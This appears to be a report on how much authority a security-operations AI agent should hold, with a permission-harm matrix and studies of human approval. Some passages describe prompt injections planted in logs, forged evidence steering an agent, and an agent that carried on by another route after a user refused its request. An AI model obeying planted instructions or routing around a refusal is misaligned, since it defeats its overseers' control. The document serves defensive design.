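It can be hard to tell from a role's name that it includes the power to grant permissions. Entra ID's Application Administrator role sounds like it is for managing business software, but yuri and colleagues explain that it can also add a new credential to an existing application, and that whoever uses the credential acts with the application's permissions. If one of the company's applications can assign roles, an Application Administrator may therefore gain control of the whole cloud environment.

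The same white paper rates the role as medium risk but recommends that companies guard it as carefully as a highly privileged one. The actual risk depends on which other applications a company has and what they are allowed to do, so the role's description isn't enough to determine it. Permission to edit groups needs similar care, because an agent could use it to give itself access to executives' mailboxes.

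### A method for finding combinations

To find other combinations, a team can treat each permission as a step and ask what that step makes newly possible:

1. List everything the agent's account can do, and everything the company's automation does in response.
2. For each item, write down what it gives an attacker, such as data, a way to send data, a credential or another permission.
3. Add those results to the list and ask again, until nothing new appears.
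4. Rate the whole set by the worst result on the list.

Suppose an agent can search logs and comment on tickets that suppliers can read, and a program has logged the password for the customer database. An attacker who controls the agent can find the password by searching the logs. If the agent can also connect to the database, the attacker can use the password to read the customer records and copy them into a ticket comment, where suppliers can see them. The worst result is the disclosure of every customer's data, although neither permission grants access to the database.

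The team can stop following a chain at the point where a person or an independent system has to make another decision. OpenAI's maximum completed effect, defined earlier, applies to a set of permissions as well as to a single one. For example, if a person has to approve every comment on a supplier's ticket, that chain ends with the agent holding the customer records, unless it has another way to send them.

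The rule behind the method fits in one line. If *harm(A)* is the worst result that permission *A* allows, then for any two permissions:

*harm(A and B)* ≥ the larger of *harm(A)* and *harm(B)*

Someone who holds two permissions can always ignore one of them, so adding a permission never reduces the worst-case harm. Two permissions are worse together when the worst-case harm from holding both is greater than from holding either one alone.

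Quarkslab's *Auditing application permissions in Microsoft Entra ID* finds that most of the practical risk is in the gap between the permissions administrators configure and those an account can actually reach. For example, an account can inherit Global Administrator rights through a group, and the page that lists the account's own roles won't show them. Quarkslab built a tool to trace such inheritance because doing it by hand is impractical in a large organisation.

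### Socchi's tiers

Socchi has already done much of this tracing for Microsoft's cloud. *TierZeroTable*, a project by the security company SpecterOps, describes Socchi's work as a tiered view of administrative assets in Azure, Entra ID and Microsoft Graph, based on known attack paths. Programs, including agents, use much of Microsoft's cloud through Microsoft Graph.

The top tier, Tier 0, is called the "Family of Global Admins". It contains permissions that could let someone become a Global Administrator or take over the company's whole cloud environment. Socchi labels each path to that result as direct or indirect. Broadly, an indirect path passes through something else first, such as another application's permissions.

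Maester, a tool for testing Microsoft security settings, uses the list to flag risky applications. Maester's *MT.1051* includes a shortened copy from March 2025 with 27 Graph permissions, seven with direct paths and 20 with indirect ones. Several entries explicitly combine permissions. The permission to enable and disable accounts is in Tier 0 because an attacker who also has permission to read user profiles can disable every account in the organisation. Socchi calls it "Global-Admin-like" because the attacker could demand a ransom for switching an emergency account back on.

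Microsoft also lists those two permissions as the least privileged way to disable an account, so a team that reads "least privileged" as "low risk" would badly underestimate the harm in that row.

SpecterOps' table labels takeover and disruption separately. This suits a permission-to-harm matrix better than one combined tier, because a company that has lost its accounts for a day needs a different recovery plan from one where an intruder has become an administrator.

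Tier 0 is a poor guide to which permissions can expose confidential data. It covers permissions that can give an attacker control of the environment, so none of the 27 in Maester's copy is read-only. Permission to read every mailbox could expose a company's secrets without giving an attacker access to an administrator's account. The tiers also cover only the attack paths that researchers have found, so a permission's absence from Tier 0 is weak evidence that it is safe.

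A team doesn't have to refuse every Tier 0 permission. Maester needs one of the 27 to check role assignments properly. Its advice is to ask whether a less powerful permission would be enough, and to be strict with applications from outside vendors.

### Reducing the number of checks

Ten permissions form 45 pairs and 120 triples. At ten minutes each, a team would need 7.5 hours to review the pairs and another 20 to review the triples. Twenty permissions form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. NetSPI's *Modern Adventures in Azure Privilege Escalation* counted 22,018 permissions in Azure in June 2026, enough to form about 242 million pairs.

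A team can start by rating all the permissions the agent's account will hold as a single set, because adding a permission never improves the worst case. If the worst result is acceptable, no smaller combination can be worse, so the team doesn't need to check each one. If it isn't, the team can remove one permission at a time and see whether the rating falls. Sometimes it won't, because a different chain leads to the same result, and the team then has to remove a second permission.

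The full set of permissions for an agent that both investigates and responds will usually rate high for harm. The company can then split the permissions between two agent accounts, one for reading and one for acting. If each account holds five of the ten permissions, the number of pairs that share an account falls from 45 to 20, and the number of triples falls from 120 to 20. A thief would need both accounts' tokens to use any of the other 25 pairs.

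This separation is easy to undo by accident. If both tokens are on the same computer, an attacker may steal both at once. If the reading agent sends the acting agent a free-text summary, instructions planted in a log entry can pass through the summary to the agent that can disable accounts. A fixed form is safer, with fields only for the target, an action from a short list and the alert number.

A manipulated reading agent could still enter the wrong machine in the form. Checking the target against a protected list of Tier-0 assets, as suggested earlier, would stop the acting agent from isolating a domain controller, but a false report could still lead it to isolate a healthy laptop.

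## Which permissions should an agent hold, which should need approval, and which should never be granted?

Nearly every permission that changes something at the example company rates high for at least one kind of harm, so the ratings alone can't settle which ones the agent gets. Most published proposals also consider blast radius and reversibility. They lead to roughly this rule:

- **Held:** an enforced cap limits what a misuse can affect, and people can reverse the effect faster than the damage spreads.
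- **Approval-only:** the cap or the reversal falls short, but a person can tell a good request from a bad one in the time available.
- **Never granted:** no approver could judge the request in time, or nobody could repair the harm if it went wrong.

The proposals mostly agree on when an agent may act alone. In a summary for SANS, Zeltser allows this only when the action can be reversed quickly enough to prevent the damage. In *AI in Security Operations*, Aurelius and Vitruvius (2026) let AI take low-impact, reversible actions alone, require it to notify somebody about medium-impact actions, and require approval for high-impact or irreversible ones.

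Under ASD's joint guidance, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an attacker could plant text in a log to persuade it that an action was too minor to need approval.

Refusing a permission outright has less support. When nobody can predict what a piece of code will do, Zeltser would have a person inspect and approve each run. That would allow the remote commands that the example company refuses. This review can work for a short script when there is time to read it. But an analyst who receives a 60-line script for a database server at 3 a.m., with an intruder active, probably can't work out everything it would do, so approving it would be a guess.

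A team should take a permission's enforced limits into account when applying the rule. If it ignored those limits, every read permission would fail, because nobody can undo a disclosure, and the agent would be useless. For example, the team can let the agent search logs if it first restricts the agent to logs whose disclosure the company could survive.

### Isolating a device under five proposals

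Isolation is a good case for comparing the proposals because it is easy to reverse on one laptop and disastrous on every domain controller.

At first in Zeltser's sample row, an analyst must approve each isolation, and the incident response lead must approve isolating any server or any group of more than five workstations. Every isolation alerts the on-call lead, and the help desk can release a wrongly isolated machine in minutes. If isolations are accurate for a quarter, the agent may isolate up to five workstations per incident without approval, but only after a high-confidence detection. Two false isolations in a quarter are the signal to keep or restore the approval requirement.

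A good quarter shows that the agent handles ordinary alerts well. It is weak evidence of how the agent would handle an attacker who plants false evidence, because there may have been none that quarter. Because a SOC agent reads untrusted logs, Zeltser's guide would also require either tighter limits or approval for actions with serious consequences. The five-workstation limit is therefore a more important safeguard than the track record.

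Zeltser also describes the Standing Authority Matrix, Rob Fuller's list of actions that a team approves in advance. The actions are "small and reversible by design", and each has a named approver and a documented way to undo it. Any other action must wait for a person to approve it. Isolating one laptop would probably qualify for the list, but isolating a domain controller would not.

*G8TED Framework* (Kapoor, 2025) decides each request by its circumstances. Based on 14 "risk reasons", such as a large blast radius or incomplete evidence, a policy allows the action, requires approval, denies it, or uses "shadow" mode, which records the decision without carrying it out. In Kapoor's starter policy, a Tier-0 target or a large blast radius requires approval, missing evidence leads to shadow mode, and signs of tampering with the agent's input lead to denial. The same isolation request could therefore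 get a different outcome once the missing logs arrive. Denying tampered requests is sensible, but it works only if something detects the tampering. Kapoor is developing a commercial product to enforce the framework.

Addington's design sets the agent's permissions according to the target. Separate software checks each of the agent's commands and refuses any disruptive action against a Tier-0 asset, whatever the evidence. No one can approve such a command, and a machine missing from the inventory counts as Tier-0.

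*Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a set of sample rules for SOC automation, excludes a list of critical servers from automatic isolation and requires approval to isolate other production or high-value machines. The automation may isolate the rest if a high-confidence alert agrees with outside threat intelligence.

The table applies each proposal to three targets, assuming the evidence is good. Fuller's row is inferred from Zeltser's description, and Kapoor's row applies the starter policy.

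| Proposal | Ordinary laptop | Ordinary server | Domain controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeltser | Approval at first, later alone for up to five | Approval by the incident response lead | Approval by the incident response lead |
| Fuller | Alone, if on the list | Approval, unless small and reversible | Approval |
| Kapoor | Alone | Alone or approval, depending on the blast radius | Approval |
| Addington | Alone, within a quota | Alone within a quota, or approval | Refused |
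| *Automated Response Playbook Criteria* | Alone | Approval if it is a production machine | Refused |

The main disagreement is about whether isolating a domain controller should need approval or be refused to the agent outright. Refusal can help an intruder who already controls the server. But an analyst who agrees with the agent can still isolate it from the security console with their own account, which might take a minute longer than approving a request. Refusal also prevents a hurried analyst from isolating the server with one click on "approve" and, if something outside the agent enforces it, prevents a thief with the agent's token from isolating the server. Refusal therefore seems better, as long as an analyst with the necessary access is on duty.

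Treating unknown machines as Tier-0 is harder to justify. If an intruder plugs their own laptop into the network, it won't be in the inventory, so under that rule the agent couldn't isolate it. The example company instead sends requests about unknown machines to a person.

### The argument for speed

Those who want agents to act alone argue that people have become too slow to keep up with attackers. CISA's alert of 30 November 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, describes attackers who use AI agents to automate stages of an intrusion. By then, CISA had responded to numerous such incidents at US federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. The attackers still use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but they work faster, target more organisations and try more varied routes.

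In its alert, CISA advises organisations to designate authorised users to carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, accurately summarises this as a call for advance authorisation. However, the alert appears to give that authority to people, and it doesn't recommend that an AI agent contain intrusions by itself.

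Deciding these permissions in advance also helps people respond faster. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, quotes Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos on the person at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and may have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Fried and Toledo (2026), in *5 critical gaps in incident response planning*, treat having to guess who may isolate a server as a sign of poor preparation.

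How much time an approver has depends on how fast the intruder moves. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", how long an intruder takes to get from the first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges. MalwareTech's essay *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's average for 2025 as 29 minutes and its fastest case as 27 seconds. An approver who responds in ten minutes would be in time for the average case but much too late for the fastest.

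MalwareTech doubts that AI explains the falling times, since they were falling before generative AI was widely available. In September, the essay also called AI-automated attacks extremely rare, which is hard to reconcile with the numerous incidents that CISA reported in November. But the essay is still right that many organisations lose time because the SOC recognises the attack and then waits while other departments discuss the response. If containment takes 30 minutes, even an instant verdict from an AI would come too late to stop the average intruder.

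Fear of blame adds to the delay. In CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*, Paul Nguyen, co-founder of the identity security company Permiso, says that when you take down the chief executive's email, "you're worried about getting fired". Advance approval should help, because the analyst on duty can point to a decision that someone more senior has already made.

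### The argument for caution

ASD and its partners had set different priorities in May, advising organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour by putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature. Their guidance recommends that a person approve high-impact actions beforehand, with checkpoints wherever an error would do serious damage, such as before a system reset or the deletion of critical records. It also recommends increasing an agent's independence in stages and reducing it after failures.

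CISA (2026) announced this guidance as one of its six authors, so it presumably sees no conflict with its own later advice. Containment that is approved in advance and capped nearly satisfies both documents, at least for ordinary laptops. If the example company decides in advance that its agent may isolate five laptops per incident, the agent can respond within seconds, and technicians can release all five within ten minutes. Because CISA uses the word "tested", the company must also have practised the release.

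A strict reader could still object that the joint guidance limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and that isolating the laptop of someone about to submit a bid worth millions is not obviously low-risk. The argument also doesn't extend to important servers. Isolating the order database is a high-impact action, and a general approval given months earlier is a poor substitute for a person reviewing the particular case. For those servers, the company can follow CISA more literally and give the advance authority to a named analyst.

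### When acting at once pays

A simple calculation shows how the balance between speed and error changes with the target. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *D* the extra loss from waiting for a person, and *W* the cost of acting wrongly. Acting at once pays on average when:

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

This is the same as requiring *p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*). *D* includes only the loss caused by the wait. If an intruder had taken everything of value before the alert, *D* would be small however serious the theft.

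The figures below are invented, and they assume that approval takes 20 minutes.

| What the agent would isolate | Cost of a wrong isolation (*W*) | Cost of waiting (*D*) | Acting at once pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary laptop | $100 | $5,000 | 2% |
| The order database server | $100,000 | $50,000 | 67% |
| All the domain controllers | $2,000,000 | $200,000 | 91% |

If faster approval cut *D* for a laptop to $500, the threshold would rise from 2% to about 17%. Some research systems weigh similar factors automatically. For example, *AgentSOC* (2026) ranks containment options by technical urgency, tolerance for downtime and business impact, but still allows for human approval.

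The formula behind the 2% threshold treats each alert separately, but a wrong isolation costs more when there are many at once. The threshold alone seems to justify isolating a laptop after almost any alert. SecureWorld's *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* cites a survey by the security vendor Vectra AI in which organisations received an average of 2,992 alerts a day. If each alert concerned a different laptop and 2% were real, the agent would wrongly isolate about 2,900 laptops every day. The help desk couldn't release them quickly, so each wrong isolation would cost far more than $100.

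### Why the calculation fails against an attacker

The formula becomes unreliable when an attacker can fake the evidence. A team can estimate *p* only from experience. Suppose 90 of the last 100 alerts of a certain kind were real, so the agent sets *p* to 90%. If an attacker fakes the same signs on healthy laptops, the true probability for those laptops is zero, but the agent still uses 90%.

The attacker also chooses the target and the moment, and can pick the finance department's laptops on the last day of the financial year. Wrongly isolating those laptops would do much more harm than the average the team put into the formula, because an ordinary false alarm might hit any of the 5,000 laptops on any day.

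Filtering the logs doesn't solve this. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) tested 20 prompt injections planted in log fields, and the first layer of its defence stopped three. The low score isn't surprising, because that layer looks for odd structure and known patterns rather than meaning. The design has other layers behind it, but even a filter that caught all 20 could miss a forged log entry that contains no instructions.

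A cap works without an estimate of *p*. If the agent can take at most *N* actions a day, and no wrong action costs more than *M*, then:

loss in a day ≤ *N* × *M*

Suppose the example company lets its agent isolate 20 ordinary laptops a day, and each wrong isolation costs at most $1,000. The most it can lose in a day is $20,000. Without a cap, the agent could isolate all 5,000 laptops, which would cost $5 million at the same rate and probably more because of the wait for technicians. The company can set the daily cap, *N*, based on how much it could afford to lose on a bad day.

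Limiting which machines the agent can isolate is as important as limiting how many. If the agent could also isolate the order database, a single action could cost $100,000 and the bound would no longer hold. The company therefore needs a protected list of machines that the agent may isolate.

An attacker could also use up the cap by triggering 20 false isolations, then attack another laptop. After that, the agent should pass further requests to a person, and reaching the cap should raise an alarm. Within the cap, the formula still helps decide how strong an ordinary alert must be before the agent acts on it.

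### The example company's full matrix

The ratings below describe each permission as the tools grant it, and the last column adds the limits. They cover direct harm and any intrusion that the misuse would hide or help. The company required approval for every isolation during the first quarter, then let the agent isolate laptops without approval. The company divides the permissions between a reading account and an acting account.

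| Permission | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Blast radius | Reversal | Decision and limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs | High: passwords and personal data | None | None | All stored logs | None | **Held:** security logs only, with payroll and personnel systems left out |
| Comment on tickets | High: leaks what the agent has read | Moderate: misleads analysts | Low | Everyone who can open the ticket | None once an outsider has read it | **Held:** internal tickets only |
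| Read and delete mail | High: all company mail | High: destroyed records | High: email orders stop | 5,000 mailboxes | None for reading; 30 days for deletions | **Approval-only:** an analyst adds up to 40 affected mailboxes at a time |
| Collect files and memory | High: password data for every account | None | None | 5,400 machines | None | **Approval-only:** one machine per request, and no Tier-0 servers |
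| Isolate devices | High if it releases an intruder's machine | High if it releases an intruder's machine | High: every machine cut off | 5,400 machines and some network equipment | Ten minutes for five laptops; up to 90 hours for all | **Held** for ordinary laptops, five per incident and 20 a day. **Approval-only** for ordinary servers and unknown devices. **Never** for Tier-0 servers, the SOC's own computers or any release |
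| Revoke sessions | None | None | Moderate: everyone signs in again and some programs stop | 5,500 accounts | About 17 hours of help-desk work | **Held:** employees' accounts only, ten per incident and 50 a day |
| Disable accounts | High if it re-enables an intruder's account | High if it re-enables an intruder's account | High: nobody can work | 5,500 accounts | A minute each, if an administrator can still sign in | **Approval-only:** one account per request. **Never** for emergency accounts or re-enabling |
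| Block domains and addresses | High, through missed security updates | High, through missed security updates | High: DNS stops | The whole network | Minutes, if staff can reach the firewall | **Held** for exact domain names outside a protected list, ten a day, each block ending after 24 hours. **Approval-only** for addresses |
| Close alerts | High, through a missed intrusion | High, through a missed intrusion | High, through a missed intrusion | Every alert in the queue | Seconds to reopen; none for lost time | **Held:** low-severity alerts that involve no Tier-0 server or administrator; an analyst checks 100 a day |
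| Add exclusions and change detection rules | High, through a hidden intrusion | High, through a hidden intrusion | High: a false rule isolates every laptop | 5,400 machines | Minutes for the setting; none for stolen data | **Approval-only:** each change ends after 30 days unless an analyst renews it |
| Wipe devices and delete files | Low | High: lost files and evidence | High: no working laptops | 5,400 machines and enrolled phones | Six weeks to rebuild; local files gone | **Never granted** |
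| Run remote commands | High: anything on any machine | High: anything on any machine | High: anything on any machine | 5,400 machines, including 12 Tier-0 servers | Weeks to rebuild; none for copied data | **Never granted** |
| Remove sensors and delete logs | High, through a hidden intrusion | High: lost records | High, through a hidden intrusion | 5,400 machines and all stored logs | Hours to days for sensors; none for missing records | **Never granted** |
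| Grant permissions | High: as bad as any other row | High: as bad as any other row | High: as bad as any other row | Everything in this table | Seconds to revoke; none for what happened meanwhile | **Never granted** |

The protected list for blocking contains the company's DNS servers, update servers and main suppliers. *Automated Response Playbook Criteria* has a similar list for business partners.

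The matrix is stricter on deleting logs than the joint guidance. ASD would hold each deletion request until a person had reviewed it. The company never allows the agent to delete logs, because its log store already removes old entries on a schedule and the agent has no legitimate reason to ask. The matrix and the guidance agree on granting permissions, since the guidance bars agents from changing their own privileges.

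### Disabling accounts, closing alerts and wiping laptops

The company could reasonably have decided three of these rows differently.

**Disabling ordinary accounts** requires approval, but there is a strong case for letting the agent do it alone. MalwareTech argues that companies must lock stolen credentials immediately, and that many don't because they fear disrupting the people or systems that use them. Kapoor would allow the action for a user outside Tier-0 once the evidence is good enough. The harms are also similar to those for a laptop, so there is no reason under the formula to treat accounts and laptops differently.

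The difference is that the company can easily recognise an ordinary laptop, but a few employees' accounts probably run programs that nobody has written down. Until the company has a reliable list of those accounts, the agent can revoke an employee's sessions immediately and ask a person to disable the account. Revoking sessions is only a partial substitute, because an intruder who knows the password may be able to sign in again. Once the list exists, the company could let the agent disable up to three ordinary accounts per incident.

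The agent should hold the permission for **closing alerts**, although it fails the rule on a strict reading. An analyst can reopen an alert in seconds but can't recover the days an intruder gained, and the cap on severity helps only if the severity rating is right. But if the company required approval for every closure, its analysts would have to review all 1,000 alerts a day themselves.

Whether an agent should be allowed to close alerts without approval depends on what would happen to those alerts without it. SecureWorld reports that 63% of alerts went unaddressed in the Vectra survey. In a SOC with that backlog, nobody would read most of the alerts otherwise, so the agent wouldn't be replacing a careful analyst for them. A SOC that already reads every alert has much less to gain and should probably require approval. Either way, the agent should mark the alerts it closes so that analysts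 can find them again if they later discover an intrusion.

An agent should never have permission to **wipe laptops**, although an approver could judge a request fairly easily. If an employee reports a stolen laptop, the analyst can check the report and the serial number, and a wipe may protect customer data. Intune can also require a second administrator's approval, as CISA recommended after the Stryker attack.

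The company refuses because the agent would save little time. If thieves take 30 laptops a year and an analyst needs five minutes to wipe each one, the wipes take two and a half hours a year. Rebuilding 5,000 laptops after a misuse would take technicians 2,500 hours. A company that loses hundreds of devices a year might let the agent wipe them with approval, if the device management system itself enforced the approval and limited the agent to devices that a person had already marked as stolen.

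## How much protection does human approval give?

Six rows of the example company's matrix rely on a person to approve some or all of the agent's requests. Approval helps only if the person can notice the agent's mistakes and the action can't go ahead without their consent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the first point about human oversight in general, which it considers meaningful only if the human "can independently see into the loop".

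### What a request has to contain

Suppose the agent wants to disable the account of an employee in the sales department. If the request reads "Disable compromised account? Confidence: high", the analyst has nothing to check and can only trust the agent. A useful request has four parts:

| Part | Example | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action and target | Disable one named account, which belongs to a sales employee | The approver agrees to more than they realise |
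| Original evidence | A link to the identity platform's own record of two sign-ins, 20 minutes apart, from Lyon and Singapore | The agent's summary is wrong or manipulated |
| Cost of a wrong decision | A wrong approval locks out one employee for an hour or so; a wrong refusal leaves an intruder in the customer records | The approver thinks only about the threat |
| Default | The request lapses after ten minutes and goes to a second analyst | Nobody answers and the agent proceeds anyway |

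People often can't tell what a command does when they approve it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Approval also protects only if the tool runs exactly what the analyst approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends a new check if any detail changes after the review.

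*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether users can recover from an action, and that irreversible actions need stronger warnings or extra confirmation. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another approach. In a SOC, a refusal should therefore cover the goal as well as the command. If an analyst refuses to let the agent isolate a server, the agent shouldn't block the server's address instead.

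The security company Tines argues for the fourth part in *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn't* (2026), a sponsored article in Cybersecurity Dive. It says, for example, that an absent approver's silence should not count as permission to disable an account that supports payment processing. However, refusing by default lets a real intruder stay in. In the example company, the agent can at least revoke the employee's sessions while it waits for approval.

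### When the evidence is planted

Suppose an attacker forges log entries that make the finance director's account look stolen. The agent treats them as real and writes a clear, sensible request to block the account, with a timeline. The analyst approves it, and the finance director loses access on the day of a large payment. The agent hasn't lied to anyone, and a better-written request would have been more convincing.

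*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates deliberate versions of this, where attackers produce harmless-looking summaries to exploit reviewers' automation bias. This bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly.

A link to the original log helps the analyst notice when the agent has misread the log or followed planted instructions, but it doesn't expose a false log entry, because the analyst will read the same forgery. For that, the analyst needs either a second record that the attacker couldn't write to, such as the identity platform's sign-in history, or a call to the finance director on a number from the staff directory. A call takes a few minutes and is hard to fake for an attacker who can only write to a log field.

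In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, software can approve actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this software sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A human approver could likewise look at the evidence before reading the agent's summary.

### How often analysts follow a wrong verdict

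In October 2026, the Russian site SecurityLab reported that analysts who had been told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts working without it (Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*). The figure very probably comes from a Microsoft trial that found a ratio of 2.7 (Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*).

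Bono randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 reported emails to classify as malicious or not. One group, of 56 analysts, saw the agent's verdict and its reasons. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. The third group saw the emails in the agent's order without knowing that the agent had set it. The agent had classified all the emails correctly, so Bono created errors by swapping the verdict and explanation on some. Each queue contained one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict.

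| The agent's false verdict | Wrong answers with the agent | Wrong answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| "Not malicious" | 46% | 17% |
| "Malicious" | 54% | 48% |

Only the first difference is statistically clear. Bono concludes that analysts were not rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts. That is a fair reading of the comparison, but each analyst saw only one such email, so the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. Over half of the analysts (54%) agreed with a wrong "malicious" verdict, which is discouraging because a request to disable an account is the same kind of verdict with an action attached. However, the control group did almost as badly on the same emails.

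The 46% matters most for closing alerts, which the example company's agent does alone while an analyst checks 100 closures a day. An analyst who sees "closed as harmless" before looking at the alert will probably miss more. The company should hide the agent's verdict until the analyst has recorded their own. Bono instead concludes that analysts shouldn't spend time on emails the agent considers harmless, because they mostly agree with it anyway. That makes sense for saving time, and the trial found large productivity gains, but it would leave nobody to catch an attacker who has manipulated the agent into closing a real alert.

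Analysts don't always defer to an AI in live work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working SOC. The assistant drafted a verdict of "malicious" on seven tickets that analysts then closed as benign. It had clearly erred on only one of them, so the analysts were applying their own judgment to the others. We can't tell from these disagreements how many wrong verdicts the analysts accepted.

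### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them after receiving too many. Most measurements of it concern coding agents. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, then reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

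In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an analyst would. Anthropic also published the result while making the checker its default. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to look dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

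Better requests help. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor, but had earlier built the report from data the user said must not leave. Each volunteer used one of four versions of the request:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
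|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Also the exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best version, the volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and where the violation depended on several linked steps, the rearrangement made no difference. Hossain and colleagues recruited the volunteers through social media, and trained analysts may do better. But far fewer than half of the requests analysts see would be unsafe, so they would have less reason to be suspicious.

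The usual remedy for fatigue is to reduce the number of requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer who gets five requests reads each one carefully, while one who gets hundreds starts approving everything. The drop from 17% to 5% supports this. The results of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) are less encouraging. In that study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day, which included seven actions outside its task. Some handled approvals one action at a time, and others set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never".

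The rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the people who used them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and users approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that ran. The two designs differed in other ways, so Yan doesn't show that fewer prompts cause worse decisions. But the study suggests that a team that marks a row "approval-only" because it can't decide may just be postponing a decision that somebody will make badly later.

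### Approval by a second administrator

The second-administrator approval that CISA recommended for Intune after the Stryker attack limits what one stolen account can do. Microsoft's *Use Access policies to require Multi Admin Approval* lists what the approval can cover:

- wiping, retiring or deleting devices
- deploying apps, and deploying scripts to Windows devices
- changes to administrators' roles
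- changes to device categories
- changes to the approval policies themselves

When an administrator requests a protected action, Intune holds it until a different account in the approver group approves it, even if the requester belongs to that group. An attacker with one ordinary administrator's account can therefore request a wipe of 5,000 laptops but can't carry it out. If nobody answers a request within 30 days, it expires and the action doesn't run.

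Approval originally covered signed-in administrators, but not automated tools using their own accounts. According to the software company Patch My PC, Microsoft has since extended it to those tools, which would include an agent. A company can exempt a particular program, but a second administrator must approve the exemption too.

The example company doesn't let its agent wipe devices, so this approval mainly protects its human administrators' accounts. The list also leaves out isolating devices, disabling accounts and reading mail, so the company has to arrange approval for those in another way.

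The second administrator can be misled like any other approver. Intune shows them some details of the request and a justification written by whoever made it. It doesn't notify approvers of new requests, and Microsoft suggests contacting them directly about urgent ones. An attacker could also contact them directly, so the approver should call the requester back on a known number.

McMurry (2026), in *CISA Got It Partially Right. Here's What They Missed*, raises the more serious objection that an attacker with Global Administrator rights can create a second account, make it an approver and approve the wipe within minutes. McMurry writes for a security vendor and doesn't report testing this, but the attackers at Stryker reportedly created a new Global Administrator account.

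A company can keep the approvers and the policy settings under separate authority. Microsoft recommends a custom role for managing approval policies, separate from the much broader Intune Administrator role. Each policy protects one type of resource, so if a company requires approval only for wipes, one person can still change the roles and the policies. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies CM0111* covers approval for policy changes and warns about making the wrong accounts approvers. The company also has to restrict who can edit the approver group in Entra ID, since adding an account there might bypass Intune's checks.

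This reply works against an attacker with an Intune administrator's account. It is much weaker against a Global Administrator, who controls the roles and groups that the separation depends on. McMurry would therefore let nobody hold that role permanently, and administrators would activate it for a short time, using a physical security key each time. McMurry also proposes ending an account's sessions automatically after five wipes in 15 minutes. At the rate reported for Stryker, the first five wipes would take less than a second, and the attacker would wipe another 444 devices every minute until the sessions actually ended. A limit that blocks the sixth wipe before it starts would work better.

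### The cost in analysts' time

If the example company's agent makes 40 requests a day and each takes three minutes to review, approvals take two hours, a quarter of one analyst's shift. Three minutes is a reasonable guess because the analysts in Bono's trial spent roughly two minutes on an average email, and a request to isolate a server may also need a phone call.

Few SOCs have two hours to spare. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a 2025 SANS survey in which two-thirds of SOC teams couldn't keep pace with their alerts. In the Vectra AI survey cited earlier (reported by Antipov), 71% of the 1,450 practitioners said they put off important work at least two days a week to deal with alerts.

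Suppose the 40 requests consist of 16 to disable accounts, ten to collect files, six to block addresses and eight of other kinds. The company could make these changes one after another:

| Change | Decisions a day | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 120 minutes |
| Cap: the agent disables up to three ordinary accounts per incident alone, which removes 12 requests | 28 | 84 minutes |
| Fewer approval-only rows: the agent loses the permission to block addresses and blocks exact domain names instead, which removes six | 22 | 66 minutes |
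| Grouping: the analyst reviews the ten file collections as four incidents, at five minutes each | 16 | 56 minutes |

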